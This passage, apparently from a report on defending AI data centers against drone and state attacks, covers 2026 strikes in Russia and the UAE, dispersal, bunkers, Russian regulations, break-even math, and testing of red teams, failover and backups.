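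TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026) reports that interest in backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus is growing and that some businesses have already begun moving work. Mikhail Lobotsky, who runs the Russian provider Cloud.ru, told Kommersant that his company arranges such backups case by case, depending on the data, the design of the customer's systems and the law.

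Before an attack, an operator should sort its data into what may leave the country, what may leave with permission, and what must stay, and it should obtain any permission it needs. After the March strikes, the Emirati insurance platform had to wait for its regulator's approval while its service was down. An AI company may be able to keep a trusted checkpoint abroad even if its users' records have to stay at home, though export controls could prevent this.

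### Spreading a campus over several sites

After the Iranian attacks, the United Arab Emirates began to revise its plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus covering ten square miles of Abu Dhabi, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Four unnamed sources said the project would now probably become a network of data centers across the country. The first phase, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster near an air base that hosts US troops, is expected to continue with some added protection. Officials are also considering air defenses, underground halls and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data.

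G42, the Emirati company leading the project, told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review. Reuters could not determine how close the authorities were to a final plan or how the changes would affect its cost.

If the UAE split the 5 gigawatts equally among ten sites, an attacker who disabled three would remove 30% of the capacity, whereas losing a shared power supply on a single campus might stop everything. But all ten sites would still be within range of the same drones, and Iran damaged two separate Amazon facilities in the country within about a day. Dispersal would therefore reduce the loss from each hit much more than the chance of being hit.

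Dispersing chips works better for serving users than for training, because the chips in a training run have to keep combining their results. With the replicas that Salpekar and colleagues described in 2026, only the data exchanged between buildings would have to travel farther, but the amount can still be large.

Suppose a company trains a trillion-parameter model at two distant sites. At two bytes per parameter, each exchange between the sites carries 2 terabytes. One training step takes 20 seconds of computing, and the chips sit idle while the data travels. The table shows what this idle time would add to a 60-day run on 100,000 accelerators, at $2.50 per accelerator-hour.

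| Connection between the sites | Waiting time per step | Length of the run | Extra computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed, one site | 0 seconds | 60 days | None |
| 10 terabits per second | 1.6 seconds | 65 days | $29 million |
| 1 terabit per second | 16 seconds | 108 days | $288 million |

These are rough figures. Engineers can often send data while the chips keep computing, which avoids some of the delay. They can also exchange results less often. Exchanging them once every 100 steps would remove almost all of the delay, even on the slower line, but the two copies of the model would drift apart between exchanges. The engineers would have to check that the finished model was as good as one trained with more frequent exchanges.

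Distance matters little here. A signal needs at least 29 milliseconds to travel from Moscow to Kemerovo in Siberia, nearly 3,000 km away, and back, according to Centrum.cz's *Po úderech na Yandex chce Rusko datové centrum sudného dne* (2026). That is too slow for some banking systems but adds little to an exchange that takes seconds. Line capacity is the expensive part.

Many companies would probably do better to train at one site and send checkpoints to another. This doesn't slow the training, but if an attack destroys the training site, the company has to find another cluster before it can continue. Spreading the training across sites is worth the extra money if the company could not accept that wait.

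### Nets, walls and bunkers

Operators can make a site harder to damage even if they don't stop the attack. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, a data center research and certification company, suggested to Stokel-Walker that operators put protective screens around outdoor equipment and hang nets that obstruct the view from above. Autonomy Global's *Drone Threat to Data Centers* argues that a near miss can do far less harm than a direct hit, and that screening and concealment need no special legal authority.

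Light protection will not stop a large warhead. Olshansky doubts that physical protection can work at all in a war zone, because no fire-suppression system can cope with a direct hit from a bomb, missile or drone. He thinks real protection would require a site deep underground, which he considers unrealistic.

In Russia, an underground data center would cost 30–40% more per megawatt than one on the surface, according to tv3.lt's *„Turime lįsti po žeme“*. An equipment rental executive quoted there attributes the difference to reinforcement, waterproofing, ventilation shafts, evacuation routes and hoists for lowering equipment. People in the industry told Kommersant the difference would be 40% but thought running costs would account for more of it. Servers produce heat constantly, and the operator has to move it to the surface.

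Nikita Tsaplin, chief executive of the hosting company RUVDS, told Kommersant that groundwater and wastewater are a danger to underground sites, and that all the connections to such a site usually enter through one shaft. That shaft is a single point of failure. His company runs a data center in a former Soviet bunker, so he has little reason to exaggerate the drawbacks. He considers geographic dispersal the best protection.

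The sites under discussion are also small. Analysts told Kommersant that Russia might need five to ten underground sites in five years' time, each with up to 10 MW. Together they would have at most a tenth of the power of a gigawatt campus. The governor of the Kemerovo region has proposed larger sites, with buildings of 10 to 16 floors in disused coal pits. He wants to cool them with groundwater, but the pits would probably flood if the pumps stopped, according to Centrum.cz.

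### Spare equipment

Spare power and cooling equipment shortens the outage if the building survives. Roman Chustuzian, senior investment director at the Russian investment firm KAMA FLOW, told Kommersant that replacing a data center's power and cooling equipment takes two to six months. A new building takes about a year and a half, and replacing a supercomputer under sanctions could take two years. On these figures, a full set of spares would save up to six months after limited damage but no time after the loss of the whole building, because construction would take longer than replacing the equipment.

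The estimate of two to six months is much shorter than the 24 months assumed for transformers on the invented campus. Russian data centers are smaller and may need equipment that is easier to find. An operator should ask its own suppliers before deciding that spares aren't worth buying.

### Who may stop a drone

Radar, cameras and radio sensors can warn staff that a drone is coming, but the operator may have few legal ways to stop it. Aviation law generally forbids jamming drones or shooting them down without official permission, Stokel-Walker writes. Jamming may also fail, since some newer drones send no radio control signals. In the United States, operators can't legally install surface-to-air missiles, according to Network World's *War in Middle East raises concerns about physical data center security* (2026).

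A Russian decree signed on August 24, 2026 allows the state to take temporary control of critical infrastructure if its owner fails to protect it. The grounds include ineffective measures against drone attacks and slow restoration of service, according to Kommersant. In many other countries, owners would have no right to stop a drone attack themselves.

Only the state can provide serious air defense, and it has many other things to defend. Kommersant reported that Anton Averyanov, head of the Russian technology group ST IT, questioned how many of the country's roughly 250 data centers the defense ministry could cover, and how quickly. An army may also move an air defense battery from a data center to the front or to a power station without asking the data center's owner.

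### Russia's measures after the October strikes

In late October, Russia's digital ministry approved guidance on protecting data centers from drones. The guidance sorts critical sites into three categories by what would happen if an attack disabled them. The category definitions are from Kommersant, and the building recommendations are from iXBT's *Стратегические российские дата-центры предложили прятать под землёй* (2026).

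| Category | Effect of losing the site | Recommended building |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Could disrupt key state functions for an hour or more | Underground or in a bunker |
| K2 | Could disrupt important regional or industry systems for four hours or more | Permanent building above ground |
| K3 | Serious losses for individual organizations, without large consequences for the state | Ordinary building above ground |

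The guidance covers planned, unfinished and working sites, whoever owns them. Planners should consider the distance to borders, airfields, energy facilities and transport hubs. Walls should protect the server halls, cooling and power from shock waves and fragments. Owners of existing sites should make them less visible from the air. The Insider also reports that the ministry wants a joint situation center where operators, emergency services and the armed forces can coordinate. Companies expect the measures to raise their prices by about 10%.

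Sorting sites by consequence is a sensible way for the state to decide which ones to protect first, but it works less well as a guide for an AI company. A private site that trains language models would probably count as K3, even if its equipment were worth more than everything in a K1 bunker. Its owner would need a stricter standard than the state recommends.

The decree of November 2 gave private data centers ten days to set aside 10% of their space and power. They can keep using or renting out this reserve, but if the government subcommission asks for it, they must hand it over within 24 hours at a price the subcommission caps.

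The size of the reserve is uncertain. One estimate in Vedomosti puts the total power supply of commercial sites at 900–1,000 MW, which would make the reserve 90–100 MW. Another puts it at about 500 MW, which would make the reserve up to 50 MW. The decree doesn't specify whether the 10% refers to the power connected to a site or the power available to its servers. The three Yandex sites that drones hit had a combined capacity of about 115 MW, so on either estimate the commercial reserve could not have replaced all of them.

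The decree also applies to corporate data centers. Dmitry Panyshev of the data center company RTK-TsOD told Kommersant that, by various estimates, they hold more than 70% of the country's capacity. If that is right, including them could make the reserve about three times as large. But he also said spare capacity is harder to find in Moscow and St. Petersburg than elsewhere.

Industry sources disagree about how much capacity is free. One told Kommersant that commercial sites were almost 100% full. The head of a consortium of storage developers told Kommersant's radio station that about 30% of commercial capacity was idle as a reserve. TechRadar reports that Moscow has only about 50 MW unused and that nearly 90% of cloud resources nationwide are occupied. Most of these accounts suggest that the government would have to take the 10% from paying customers.

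Those customers would then lose service because of an attack on someone else. The source who described the sites as full sees two possible outcomes. Operators could offer a "risk" tariff to customers they might disconnect at 24 hours' notice, or they could leave the 10% idle and bear the loss themselves. Such a tariff might suit AI training, since a company can save a checkpoint and stop, but it would be very unsuitable for a hospital. Chustuzian estimates that the reserve is worth 15–20 billion rubles a year across the commercial market, more than a tenth of its 2025 revenue of 148 billion.

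The 24-hour deadline is also doubtful. Timofei Voronin, a researcher at Moscow State University, told Vedomosti that installing, connecting and testing servers takes several days to several weeks. The government could test the deadline by calling in the reserve at a few sites and timing the handover.

### When protection pays for itself

Chustuzian compared the cost of protection with the cost of a strike. Even if shelters, nets, sensors and duplicate connections add 5–10% to the price of a site, he told Kommersant, that is nothing beside losing 87% of its value and months of service. TechRadar's *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed* (2026) repeats the figures. Protection breaks even when:

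Chance of a strike over the site's lifetime = C ÷ (L × E)

C is the cost of protection and L is the loss from a strike, both as shares of the site's value. E is the fraction of that loss that the protection prevents. If protection costs 5% of the site's value and prevents the whole 87% loss, it breaks even when the chance of a strike is 0.05 ÷ 0.87, or about 6%.

| Assumption | Protection costs 5% | Protection costs 10% |
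|---|---|---|
| Prevents the whole loss | 6% | 11% |
| Halves the loss | 11% | 23% |
| Prevents the whole loss, and the servers are worth twice the rest of the site | 2% | 4% |
| Halves the loss, and the servers are worth twice the rest of the site | 4% | 8% |

The last two rows matter for AI facilities because Chustuzian's cost estimates for new data centers exclude servers, which he says cost more than the building and its plant. If his 5–10% also refers to the building and plant alone, while the 87% loss applies to everything inside, protection is much better value. It is reasonable to assume that an AI site's servers are worth twice as much as the rest.

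All of this depends on an investor's figures, and Chustuzian did not explain where the 87% came from. The estimate also leaves out lost income, and including it would lower the break-even chance further. But nets and screens may prevent much less than half the loss from a heavy warhead. A company with several sites also gains less if protecting one sends the attackers to another.

By the same formula, bunkers look expensive. If building underground adds 30–40% to the price and prevents the whole loss, it breaks even when the lifetime chance of that loss is about 34–46%, or 11–15% if the servers are worth twice as much as the rest of the facility. Few owners outside a war zone could justify assuming a 34–46% chance.

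For large Russian sites, the chance of attack may be high enough to justify protection. Drones attacked five of the country's data centers between October 8 and 18. Published counts of Russian data centers range from 181 to about 250, so the attacks reached 2–3% of them. If every month were like October, an average site's chance of attack would pass the 11% threshold in four to six months. The attackers chose large sites with well-known owners, so the risk was probably much higher for those sites and lower for small regional hosts.

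### Rehearsing decisions on paper

An operator can find many mistakes in a plan by running a tabletop exercise before it spends money on construction. In the exercise, the people who would manage a real attack talk through an invented one while an organizer gives them new information in stages. The organizer can draw much of this information from the events of 2026. For example, the fire department cuts the power and won't say when it will come back on, and the police close the street, so nobody can inspect the servers. Two days later the backup provider is attacked, and a regulator hasn't yet approved moving the data abroad.

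These exercises show whether people know who can make each decision, but not whether the generators will start or the backup files will open. An organizer who knows the plan too well may also write a scenario the plan can handle, so it helps to have someone else choose the attack, for example by picking the most damaging pair of failures from the dependency map.

Analysts can prepare the questions more systematically with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control. They first list the losses they want to prevent, then work out who or what controls each process, and ask what would happen if an instruction came at the wrong time or never came. They might discover, for example, that the fire department can order a power shutdown after a fire but nobody has clear authority to reverse it.

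Comer and Young used STPA to develop a pared-down design for an AI data center intended to resist a hostile state. They removed unnecessary steps, defined how each remaining controller should behave, and then repeated the process. In their March 2026 slides, they claim agreement on strategy in two days instead of two months, but give no comparison to support this. They also found that the work needed subject specialists and, for major departures from the standard method, a facilitator. The exercise only produced a design, so it doesn't show that the site would survive an attack.

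### Red teams

A red team is a group the operator hires to think and act like an attacker within agreed limits. Its members might try to enter a building, persuade an employee to share a password or alter a test copy of a model. They can't carry out destructive attacks, such as burning down a hall, but they can stop once they have reached something important, and the planner can use the dependency map to estimate what a real attacker could have done from there.

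The testing team needs the same resources as the attackers in the design basis threat. If the threat includes a recruited insider, the operator should give the team an employee's badge and account. If the team fails to get in during a two-week test, that is only weak evidence that the facility could keep out a state that can prepare for years. The operator should keep the findings confidential, fix the weaknesses, and have someone check the fixes later.

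### Switching to the backup site

The most convincing way to test a backup site is to move real users there, starting with a small share at a quiet hour and eventually moving all of them at a time of high demand. The operator should then shut off the connection to the main site, since a hidden dependency may not show up while both are running. For example, a third site that needs the login system at the other two would fail this test immediately.

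Testing the switch to a backup site can cause an outage, which is one reason companies put it off. But an outage during a scheduled test, with every engineer present and the main site intact, is much easier to repair than one during an attack. Staff should also practice moving back to the main site. Amazon's outage in October 2025 lasted long after engineers had repaired the original fault, partly because too many systems were recovering at once.

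A few successful tests don't prove much. If a switch has worked ten times in a row, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is still about 26%. After 60 successes, or one a month for five years, the limit falls to about 5%. Both limits assume the system hasn't changed between tests, so the operator should test again after any large change.

### Restoring from backup against the clock

A backup test should assume that the original site no longer exists. The people on duty choose a recent copy, find machines to run it on and try to restore the service within a time limit set in advance. They can't use passwords, instructions or software stored at the lost site. In Daejeon, nearly every destroyed system had a backup, but full recovery took about three months.

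Small tests can be misleading about how long a full recovery would take. Over a 100-gigabit-per-second line, an engineer could restore a 1-terabyte checkpoint in 80 seconds and report a success, but restoring 50 petabytes of customers' files at the same speed would take about 46 days. The operator should test at least one large restore in full, or measure the speed over several hours and calculate how long the full restore would take.

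To test a restored model checkpoint, engineers should not only open the file but also resume training from it for a while and compare the results with the original record of the run. They should sometimes practice with an older checkpoint too, in case tampering makes the recent ones untrustworthy.

Regulators can discourage honest tests without meaning to. If the state can seize a site for poor protection or slow recovery, as the Russian decree allows, its owner has reason not to record a failed test. A regulator could promise not to punish operators for weaknesses they find themselves and repair by an agreed date.

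### A checklist for judging a plan

An insurer, regulator or board member can judge much of a plan without knowing the site's weak points. Six questions cover the essentials:

1. **What rule defines the worst case?** The answer should specify which safeguards the planner counted and why. "Two buildings, no active safeguards" is a rule that others can check, while "a severe but realistic attack" is not.
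2. **Which attackers does it cover?** Look for insiders, covert sabotage and attacks from the air, and for the number of places each attacker can hit at once.
3. **How many simultaneous losses can the company survive?** A person familiar with Yandex's systems told the news outlet The Bell that losing one data center need not be critical, but that two would cause serious problems and three could threaten its main services, according to ua.news' *Удары дронов могли вывести из строя все три суперкомпьютера «Яндекса»*. Every operator should know its own threshold and have tested it.
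4. **When did staff last restore the service from backup?** Ask for the date, the amount of data, the time it took and what went wrong. A test with no problems at all may have been too easy.
5. **Who is responsible for anything worse than the plan covers?** There should be a named agency or person who has agreed to the task. If the operator expects the air force to stop drones, somebody in the air force should know about it.
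6. **What would force a revision?** A yearly review is too slow by itself. An attack on a similar site, new buildings, a military customer or a failed test should each start a new one. So should a public threat, such as the video in which Iran's armed forces named the UAE's Stargate campus as a potential target in April 2026.
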